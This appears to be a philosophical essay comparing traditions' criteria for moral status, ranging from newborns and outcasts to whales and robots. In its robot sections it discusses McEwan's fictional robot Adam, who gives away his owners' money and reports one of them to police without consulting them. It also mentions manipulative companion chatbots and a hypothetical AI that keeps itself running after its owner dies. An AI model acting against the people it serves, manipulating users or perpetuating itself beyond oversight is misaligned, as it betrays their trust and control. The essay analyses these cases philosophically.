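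Philosophers don't always accurately report what the people around them think. Some have claimed that individual consent to medical research is alien to communal African societies. Barugahare cites a study in rural Ghana in which 90% of the participants had no formal education. Most of them, including most of the chiefs, said that a chief's permission was very important but couldn't replace the individual's own consent. He concludes that Western influence can't explain their answers. That is hasty, because people who never went to school may still go to church or listen to the radio. But the study is a good reason to ask people what they believe instead of inferring it from proverbs.

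Even a perfect survey of the world's adults would leave out newborns, animals and people with the most severe impairments, because they can't answer it. Almost every criterion already protects the adults who would respond.

### When traditions agree

A view is more likely to be right if different people reach it independently. Jains and Buddhists in India, Bentham in England and Wang Yangming in China all thought that people should care about an animal's suffering, which seems to be evidence that suffering matters morally.

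The strength of this evidence depends on how independent these thinkers were, and they were probably less independent than they seem. Jains and Buddhists lived in the same region and argued with each other, and Wang knew Buddhist thought well. Bentham had at least heard of Indian views. In the footnote where he asks whether animals can suffer, he observes that the Hindu and Muslim religions had paid some attention to animals' interests.

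Their agreement supports the view that a being's capacity to suffer gives people a reason to care about it, but not Singer's claim that nothing without that capacity matters for its own sake. A Jain thinks an insect has a moral claim because it has a self and can feel, and she extends the same concern to plants. Wang thought a humane person would regret even shattered tiles.

Traditions can also agree because they share a bias. Aristotle and Xunzi independently ranked humans above other animals, but both may have been biased toward their own species. Most ancient societies accepted slavery, and their agreement doesn't make it any more defensible. Agreement that animals' suffering matters is somewhat more convincing, because it goes against the interests of the people who agree.

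People sometimes accept the same rule for different reasons. Bhakuni suggests that a Hindu doctor might ask for consent because respecting her patients is part of her *dharma*, or path of righteousness, whereas a Western bioethicist might appeal to the patient's autonomy. Their agreement is some evidence for the rule but none for either reason. Similarly, people who agree that nobody may kill a newborn could disagree completely about what gives her moral status.

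### Relativism and a disputed whale

In 2004, Canada's fisheries department tried to return a lost young orca called Luna to his pod. The Mowachaht/Muchalaht First Nation stopped the operation. They said the whale was Tsux'iit, home to the spirit of their recently deceased chief, Ambrose Maquinna, and that officials should respect his wish to stay. Jecker, Atuire and colleagues (2024), in *Religion Welcome Here*, use the dispute to illustrate how people with deeply different beliefs can deal with one another.

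Moral relativists think that moral claims are true or false only relative to a tradition. A relativist could say that moving the whale was right by the department's standards and wrong by the First Nation's, but that wouldn't tell an official which standards to follow in deciding whether to move it. The same problem arises within a single country when its people disagree. According to Barugahare, ethnic groups in Uganda are deeply divided over euthanasia because of their indigenous beliefs.

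Relativism also undermines the boldest part of the charge of Western bias, because if each tradition's criteria are correct for its own members, the usual criteria are correct in the West. Critics could still object to exporting them, but a tradition that approved of exporting its values would be doing nothing wrong by its own standards.

Metz argues that relativism about philosophy refutes itself, because relativists present it as true for everyone. This argument is less effective against someone who is a relativist only about morality. She can consistently say that moral truths vary and that this is true for everyone, since it is a claim about morality and not a moral rule.

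### Wiredu's universalism

Universalists think some moral principles hold for everyone. In his book *Cultural Universals and Particulars* (1996), Wiredu argued that people from different cultures couldn't understand one another at all unless they shared basic ways of thinking, which he traced to human biology. He also thought no society could survive without what he called sympathetic impartiality, the ability to imagine oneself in others' positions and adjust one's own interests to theirs. He distinguished this principle from customs, such as those about marriage, which can reasonably vary.

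Wiredu was also the leading advocate of what he called conceptual decolonisation. African philosophers who study in English or French absorb concepts along with the language, and he wanted them to ask whether those concepts still made sense in their own languages. If a problem disappeared when he translated it into Akan, he became suspicious of it. But he thought a philosopher should then give reasons that speakers of any language could assess, so he avoided the genetic fallacy.

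His method works well on the question of whether a newborn is a person. An Akan speaker might ask whether *onipa* here means a human being or a morally mature person. Translating the question removes that confusion, but it doesn't supply a criterion for moral status, because neither answer settles whether others may kill the newborn.

Under sympathetic impartiality, the official in Luna's case should imagine losing a chief and believing that he had come back. This is useful advice, but Wiredu was mainly concerned with reconciling human interests, so his principle leaves open how much the whale's own interests count.

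### The pluriversal approach

Jecker and colleagues describe people with radically different beliefs as living in different worlds. In their "pluriversal" approach, these worlds should coexist as long as they don't harm people or destroy other worlds. Jecker and colleagues ask everyone to be civil and tolerant, treat people justly, make sure they feel heard, avoid dominating others, and support change from within communities. In Luna's case, they would have the department and the First Nation respect each other's laws and look for a compromise.

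The approach of Jecker and colleagues is at its best in a case from Ghana, where villagers drive out women accused of witchcraft and sometimes attack or kill them. They condemn the violence, but ending belief in witchcraft isn't their main aim. They favour working with chiefs, who can signal that a woman may come home, and with churches, which can declare her free of her supposed powers. This may well protect more women than telling their neighbours that witches don't exist.

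Spitale, Germani and colleagues (2025), in *On Religious Influence in Bioethics*, criticise the earlier version of the approach that Jecker presented at a conference. They think its principles are either truisms that secular bioethicists already accept or liable to conflict, as when a religion that people are supposed to tolerate gives men power over women. They also argue that the approach undermines itself, because if incompatible perspectives are equally valid, so is the perspective of someone who rejects the approach. The published version avoids this second objection, because Jecker and colleagues deny that all claims to knowledge are equally valid, but its principles can still conflict.

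Spitale and colleagues prefer human rights and public reason, the practice of justifying rules by reasons that people of any religion or none could accept. Jecker and colleagues doubt that such a shared language is neutral. They cite the Confucian bioethicist Ruiping Fan, who thinks Childress and Beauchamp's four principles are merely a condensed version of modern Western liberalism. But a government has to give some reason for a law that binds everyone, and a reason that only one group could accept is a poor justification to everyone else.

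Neither approach can determine who has moral status. Jecker and colleagues rule out harming people, but opponents of abortion think that abortion harms a person, while supporters think that banning it does. Spitale and colleagues argue that strict bans dominate women. They cite figures showing that women seek abortions at about the same rate where abortion is illegal (37 per 1,000) as where it is legal (34 per 1,000). These figures don't show whether a foetus has moral status, but even someone who gives it full moral status should take them seriously, since they suggest that bans save few foetuses while making abortion more dangerous.

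It is also unclear what it means to destroy a world. *Justice Before Pluriversality*, a response to the 2024 paper, quotes that paper's explanation that it means "eliminating other ways of knowing, being, and acting". A teacher who persuaded a whole village that there are no witches would seem to have destroyed a world in this sense, though she might have helped the village a great deal.

The Canadian official gets the most practical advice from the pluriversal approach, which covers whom to talk to and how. If the talks fail, she still has to decide what to do. Luna stayed where he was, and in March 2006 a tugboat's propeller killed him. Judging whether people wronged him by leaving him there requires a view about what they owed a whale.

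## How the views decide hard cases, from newborns to robots

Singer and Metz would both say that people could wrong Luna, Singer because the whale could suffer and Metz because people could befriend him. The views disagree more about other cases. In the table, "full" means the highest moral status, and "yes" means others can wrong the being, but the view doesn't clearly rank its status. "Disputed" means people who hold the view disagree, and "unclear" means they say too little to settle the case. A question mark means the verdict is inferred from the view rather than clearly stated by its defenders.

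| Case | Kantian | Sentience | Metz | Jecker and Atuire | Confucian roles | Jain or Buddhist | Kinship |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hermit | Full | Yes | Full | Full | Disputed | Yes | By descent, yes?; by sharing, unclear |
| Newborn | Disputed | Yes, but right to life disputed | Partial | Full | Disputed | Yes | Yes? |
| Infant born without most of the brain | Disputed | None, if it can't feel | Partial at most | Full | Unclear | Jain, yes?; Buddhist, unclear | By descent, yes? |
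| Person whose community has cast them out | Full | Yes | Full | Full | Disputed | Yes | By descent, yes?; by sharing, unclear |
| Dog | Kant, none; others disagree | Yes | Partial | Can become a person | Lower than a human, if any | Yes | Varies |
| River | None | None | None, but Coates disagrees | Can become a person | Disputed | Jain, its water-beings count; Buddhist, disputed | Māori, yes |
| Social robot | Only if it can reason | Only if it can feel | None without welfare? | Can become a person | Unclear | Only if it has a self or can feel? | Possible |

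The newborn's row contains the most disagreement. *Human Stem Cell-Based Embryo Models in Implantation Research* describes a view on which being a person is a phase of life that begins some time after birth. On another version, the person is a new entity that replaces the infant. The article calls this odd, since baby albums often begin with a scan at 12 weeks, and people take it to show the same individual who later turns 18. That is a good objection to the second version but a weaker one to the first, because someone can be the same individual throughout her life and still gain rights, such as the right to vote, as she grows up.

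### An infant without most of its brain

Infants with anencephaly lack most of the brain and usually die within hours or days of birth. *Should Parents be able to Request Non-Resuscitation* cites them as an example of human beings without moral status. It bases the wrongness of killing on self-consciousness, which these infants will never have, and the duty not to cause pain on sentience, which they probably also lack.

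On Jecker and Atuire's view, a family-like tie gives such an infant full moral status. Metz doubts that it has the same dignity as other people, but still doesn't think anyone may treat it like something on a compost heap. The difference could matter if surgeons wanted to take the infant's heart to save another baby. Full moral status would normally rule that out, but partial status might not.

### The outcast

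Unlike a hermit, an outcast doesn't choose to leave her neighbours. Suppose a village drives out a woman because people believe she is a witch. She loses her home, companions and place in village life, and she can't regain them by behaving better, because she did nothing wrong.

She keeps her full status on Kant's view because she can still reason, and on Metz's because she can still love and be loved. Jecker and Atuire's later theory also protects her, since her tie to humanity doesn't depend on anyone's recognition. Her status is most at risk on Oyowe's reading of Menkiti, on which someone is a person only if a community treats them as one.

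Gyekye's view gives the outcast some protection. *The Moral Standing of Social Robots* (Jecker, Atuire and Ajei, 2022) cites his remark that others still acknowledge a human being who is not a person "as a human being, not as a beast or a tree". He was talking about people who fail morally, so an innocent outcast should have at least as much protection. But we can't tell from this remark whether her claim not to be killed is as strong as that of the people who drove her out.

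A Confucian role ethicist can say that the woman is still a daughter, so parents who helped expel her are failing in a role they still have. As with the orphan, this doesn't explain what a stranger who finds her on the road owes her. It is unclear whether the Nayaka would still consider her a relative once the sharing stopped.

### Which mistakes each tradition can correct

Views based on actual relationships risk leaving out people whom nobody loves or recognises, while those based on capacities risk leaving out people who lack them. Most of the traditions contain ideas that could include some of these people.

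African philosophers can appeal to the *okra*, the divine spark in each human being, or to the Bulsa idea that everyone is a child of persons. Both ideas apply to outcasts and infants. Confucians can appeal to Mencius's example of an onlooker who is alarmed to see a child about to fall into a well, without knowing whose child it is. Where kinship comes from descent, as it does for many Māori, relatives can disown someone but can't change her ancestry.

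Kantians can follow Korsgaard and include everyone who belongs to a kind of being that can reason. The American philosopher Lynne Rudder Baker reached a similar view. She based personhood on having a first-person perspective and the potential to develop it fully, which would have excluded some cognitively disabled people. According to *The Moral Insignificance of Self‐consciousness*, she avoided this by relying on something like species membership.

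A defender of the sentience criterion has no comparable way to include an infant that feels nothing, but may not see leaving it out as a mistake. Metz can include many human beings who can't love anyone, though with a lower status. Jains have the opposite difficulty. They include so many living things that nobody can eat without doing harm, so they treat some harms as worse than others.

With these repairs, relationalists and capacity theorists often reach the same result. A relationalist who wants to protect the outcast makes the relationship unconditional, usually by basing it on human descent. A Kantian who wants to protect the infant appeals to the kind of being it is. Both can then include every human being, but only by relying on something other than the actual relationships or working capacities that made their views attractive. Neither repair helps to include a dog, or a robot, which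 has no human parents and belongs to no species.

### Klara and Adam

Jecker, Atuire and Ajei compare two robots from novels. In Kazuo Ishiguro's *Klara and the Sun*, Klara is a loyal and affectionate companion to Josie, a sick girl, and becomes close to her family. Adam, in Ian McEwan's *Machines Like Me*, lives with a couple, Charlie and Miranda. He is brilliant and, according to a character based on Alan Turing, sentient. But he gives away the money he earned for the couple and reports Miranda for lying in court to convict a man who had raped her friend, and Charlie smashes Adam's head with a hammer.

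The three philosophers conclude that Klara is a person by the standards of ubuntu and Adam isn't. They hold that a person must commune with human beings and have "prosocial" virtues such as kindness and loyalty. Meeting both requirements is enough, so Klara can be a person even if she feels nothing. Her intelligence matters only as far as it helps her relate to people. They say that Adam is a person by Kantian and utilitarian standards, but that it is unclear whether Klara is.

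The philosopher John-Stewart Gordon replied that Adam did the right thing by reporting the lie, and that a standard that excludes him must be badly wrong. In *Two Steps Forward* (2022), Jecker, Atuire and Ajei answer that Adam deliberately ruined the family that had taken him in, without discussing it with them first. They also defend Miranda's lie by saying that the rapist had killed her friend and might kill again, but in their earlier article they say that the friend took her own life.

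Even if Adam behaved badly, that is a poor reason to deny him personhood. A teenager who reported his mother to the police might hurt his family just as much, but that would not make it any less wrong to hit him with a hammer. Jecker, Atuire and Ajei partly accept this. They say that Adam was not a mere object and that Charlie was wrong to attack him, since any social being deserves some respect.

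At the end of Ishiguro's novel, Klara is in a junkyard, her work for Josie finished. She is as kind as ever, but she no longer has a place in the family. If that place made her a person, it is unclear whether she still is one. Jecker, Atuire and Ajei say elsewhere in the article that duties to ancestors fade as the ancestors lose their connections with the community. If the same is true of robots, people could end their duties to Klara by forgetting her.

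Jecker, Atuire and Ajei would save Josie rather than Klara if they could save only one, and they think robots should make the same choice. They would also put an ordinary human before "Klara-Q+", an imaginary robot that relates to people better than any human can. This is hard to reconcile with their criterion, because Klara-Q+ has more of the qualities that they think make someone a person. They defend the choice by saying that humans judge from a human standpoint and have morally important ties to one another.

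They make an exception for people such as Hitler, whom they would leave to die to save Klara. In the original article, they explain this by factors other than moral status, such as his crimes against human communities. In the reply to Gordon, they say instead that Klara is a person and Hitler isn't. Jecker and Atuire's later theory gives every human being equal status, so they can no longer use the second explanation. But a robot still has to qualify through "sufficiently close, prosocial relationships with human beings". A human hermit is therefore a person, while a robot hermit with the same character and abilities is not.

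Others who draw on African philosophy are less favourable to robots. *Rethinking Remote Work, Automated Technologies, Meaningful Work and the Future of Work* argues that robots can't have real solidarity with human colleagues because they have no interests. A robot can cover for a colleague who is ill, but nobody can do it a favour in return. Metz holds that people can show solidarity only with a being that has welfare, which seems to lead to the same conclusion.

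### Deciding first and finding reasons later

The American philosopher David Gunkel and the Belgian philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh also defend a relational view of robots, but they don't base it on ubuntu. *The History of AI Rights Research* (2022) credits Coeckelbergh with apparently being the first to call the approach "social-relational", in a 2010 article. The two philosophers criticise a common way of reasoning about moral status:

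1. A certain property, such as sentience, is enough for moral status.
2. This being has that property.
3. Therefore this being has moral status.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh (2025), in *A Relational Approach to Moral Standing*, doubt that anyone can be sure which property matters or whether an unfamiliar being has it. They also think people usually first respond to someone or something as a being that matters, and then find properties to justify the response. A family might treat a dog as one of its members for years before anyone asks whether dogs are self-aware.

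This is often true of how people think, but it doesn't show that the properties are unimportant. Someone who has always regarded pigs as food may come to relate to them differently after she learns how much they can suffer.

Critics worry that moral status would then depend on whatever a society happens to accept. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh reply that status is a social fact, so no individual can make it up. This reply doesn't help an outcast, because her exclusion may be a social fact too.

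They have a better answer in the work of the French philosopher Emmanuel Levinas, who thought that another person we meet makes an ethical demand on us before we know anything else about them. Gunkel extends this idea to animals and possibly machines. The villagers who expelled the woman could then be wrong, because they turned away from a demand they had no power to cancel. But without mentioning what a frightened woman can feel, it is hard to explain why she makes such a demand and a chair doesn't.

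Henrik Skaug Sætra similarly argues that relationalism is a disguised version of the view it opposes, because how people relate to a being depends on its properties. Gunkel and Coeckelbergh answer that properties matter, but only as they appear to people within a relationship. If so, it is hard to explain why hurting a robot that really suffers would be worse than hurting one that only seems to, if nobody can tell the two apart.

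### Ships, elders and kin

*A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) treats personhood as a bundle of rights and responsibilities that a community confers for practical reasons. The researchers, most of them at Google DeepMind, avoid asking what a person really is. The bundle can vary, so an AI system could be answerable in court without having a right to vote.

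Leibo and colleagues take one of their examples from the law of the sea. A court can seize a ship and sell it to pay for damage it has caused, which is useful when the owner is hidden or abroad. They imagine an AI system that earns enough to pay for its own servers and keeps running after its owner dies. If it harms someone, a court could seize its money in the same way.

Leibo and colleagues also imagine an AI that has preserved a community's language and stories for generations, taught its children and advised its leaders. People might come to regard this "digital elder" as an ancestor and feel obliged to look after it. Leibo and colleagues compare this with the Whanganui River, which they say became a legal person for pragmatic reasons.

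Seizing a ship doesn't imply that anyone can wrong it, and the river's legal personality doesn't settle whether it has moral status. Leibo and colleagues would reply that communities confer moral personhood too. But a useful arrangement has to be useful to someone. A village might find it useful to give an outcast no rights, and anyone who objects has to say why her interests should count. The comparison with the river is also inexact, because the Whanganui iwi regard the river as their ancestor whether or not that helps anyone govern.

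In "Making Kin with the Machines" (2018), which Gunkel and Coeckelbergh cite with approval, the Indigenous writers Jason Edward Lewis, Noelani Arista, Archer Pechawis and Suzanne Kite draw on Hawaiian, Cree and Lakota thought to ask how people might include AI among their relations. Kite points out that computers consist partly of metals and minerals, so a relationship with an AI system is also a relationship with the earth that supplied them. On this view, a company could fail in its duties through the way it mines the materials, before it switches a machine on.

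Kinship doesn't require people to welcome every machine. The Ojibwe and the Nayaka were selective about stones, and someone who approached machines the same way would wait to see how a particular one behaved. She would also need to decide whether friendly behaviour was enough if the manufacturer had designed the machine to win her trust.

### A relational case against robot rights

The cognitive scientist Abeba Birhane also starts from relationships, but in *Robot Rights?*, Birhane and van Dijk (2020) argue that robots are not the kind of thing that can have rights. They see a robot as an artefact through which people affect one another, so they would ask what its makers and owners are doing to other people. They call debates about robot ethics "First World philosophical musings" at best, and are more concerned about biased software, exploited workers and the loss of privacy than about whether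 anyone can mistreat a robot.

Birhane argues in her doctoral thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2021), that people at the margins of society are harmed most when algorithms fail, while big technology companies and elite universities gain most from building them. She draws on Black feminist thought and wants designers to begin with the people their systems harm. Jecker, Atuire and Ajei look mainly at how a robot relates to the people who live with it, whereas Birhane looks at how people relate to one another through the machine. This difference explains how a relational approach can lead to opposite conclusions.

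Her argument is persuasive about the machines she describes, but being an artefact doesn't by itself rule out moral status. Breeders have shaped sheepdogs for centuries, and farmers use them to control sheep, yet people can wrong a sheepdog. If a robot could suffer, people could wrong it too, even though it was a product. Birhane and van Dijk's argument therefore depends on robots lacking anything comparable to a dog's experience.

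*The Algorithmic Blind Spot* (2026) argues that debates about the future moral status of machines can make documented harms to people seem less urgent, even if nobody intends this. That could be a good reason for researchers to spend their time differently, but it doesn't show that robots lack moral status, just as the urgency of famine relief doesn't show that dogs lack it.

### Manufactured attachment

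If relationships confer moral status, a company might be able to create it by designing products that people love. Pasandi and Pasandi (2026), in *Alignment Is Not Enough*, describe an experiment with 1,163 participants, who were more inclined to give an AI moral consideration if it had a physical body, behaved prosocially, made independent decisions or expressed emotion. They take this as support for a relational approach, but a manufacturer could add all four features without giving the machine any feelings.

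Companies already profit from such attachments. Pasandi and Pasandi cite a Harvard Business School study that found that the mental health of people using Replika, a companion app, got worse after the company changed the chatbots' personalities. The company may well have wronged those users, but it doesn't follow that it wronged the chatbots. The harm to the users is enough to explain what was bad about the change.

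Jecker, Atuire and Ajei can reply that attachment isn't enough, because they also require prosocial virtues. A chatbot that encouraged loneliness to keep its customers paying would fail that test. They blame such designs on the pursuit of profit and want designers to aim for robots that strengthen communities. Leibo and colleagues likewise treat companion systems that exploit people's social instincts as a danger, not a reason to give the systems rights.

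These replies exclude manipulative products but not well-designed ones. A company could sell a million patient, generous robots that feel nothing. Jecker, Atuire and Ajei judge care by behaviour and don't require an inner life, so each robot taken in by a loving family could become a person. The company would then have created many beings with strong claims against being destroyed, and its customers might have to keep paying for their upkeep.

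A relationalist could answer that the origin of an attachment doesn't matter. Evolution probably gave babies some of the features that make adults want to care for them, and parents' love is no less real for that. This is a fair point about love, but most people also think that a baby has a life that can go better or worse for her. Anyone who says the same about a robot needs evidence beyond its ability to attract affection.

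### A sentient machine that nobody loves

The opposite case is harder for views based on actual relationships. Suppose researchers accidentally create a program that suffers. It runs on a server in a locked room, it can't communicate, and nobody knows it feels anything. It has no family, no role and no observable virtues.

On Singer's view, the program's suffering matters as much as similar suffering in a human being. Jecker, Atuire and Ajei don't count the program as a person. Their principle that every social being deserves some respect protected Adam, who had lived with Charlie and Miranda, but it doesn't clearly cover a program that has never met anyone. They might answer that scientists understand consciousness too poorly for it to serve as a test. That is a reason to be careful about claiming that a machine can suffer, but if this one does, the uncertainty doesn't make its suffering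 less bad.

Gunkel and Coeckelbergh could say that the program makes a demand on the first person who discovers it. But it was suffering before then, and most people would think the discovery revealed an existing reason to help. Metz's theory handles this better because, if the program has welfare, people could in principle sympathise with it and help it, so it could have partial moral status before anyone cares about it. That depends on whether humans can feel part of a "we" with something so unlike themselves, which is the same difficulty his theory has with aliens.

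The American philosopher Jeff Sebo thinks people should give a machine some moral consideration if there is a realistic chance that it is sentient, but nobody has a reliable test for sentience. Pasandi and Pasandi report that in 2023 a team of scientists and philosophers compared AI systems with the main theories of consciousness and found that no system of the time met the criteria, though future ones might. The team's method depends on which of those theories is right, so someone could follow Sebo's advice and still not know whether the program in the locked room needs help.
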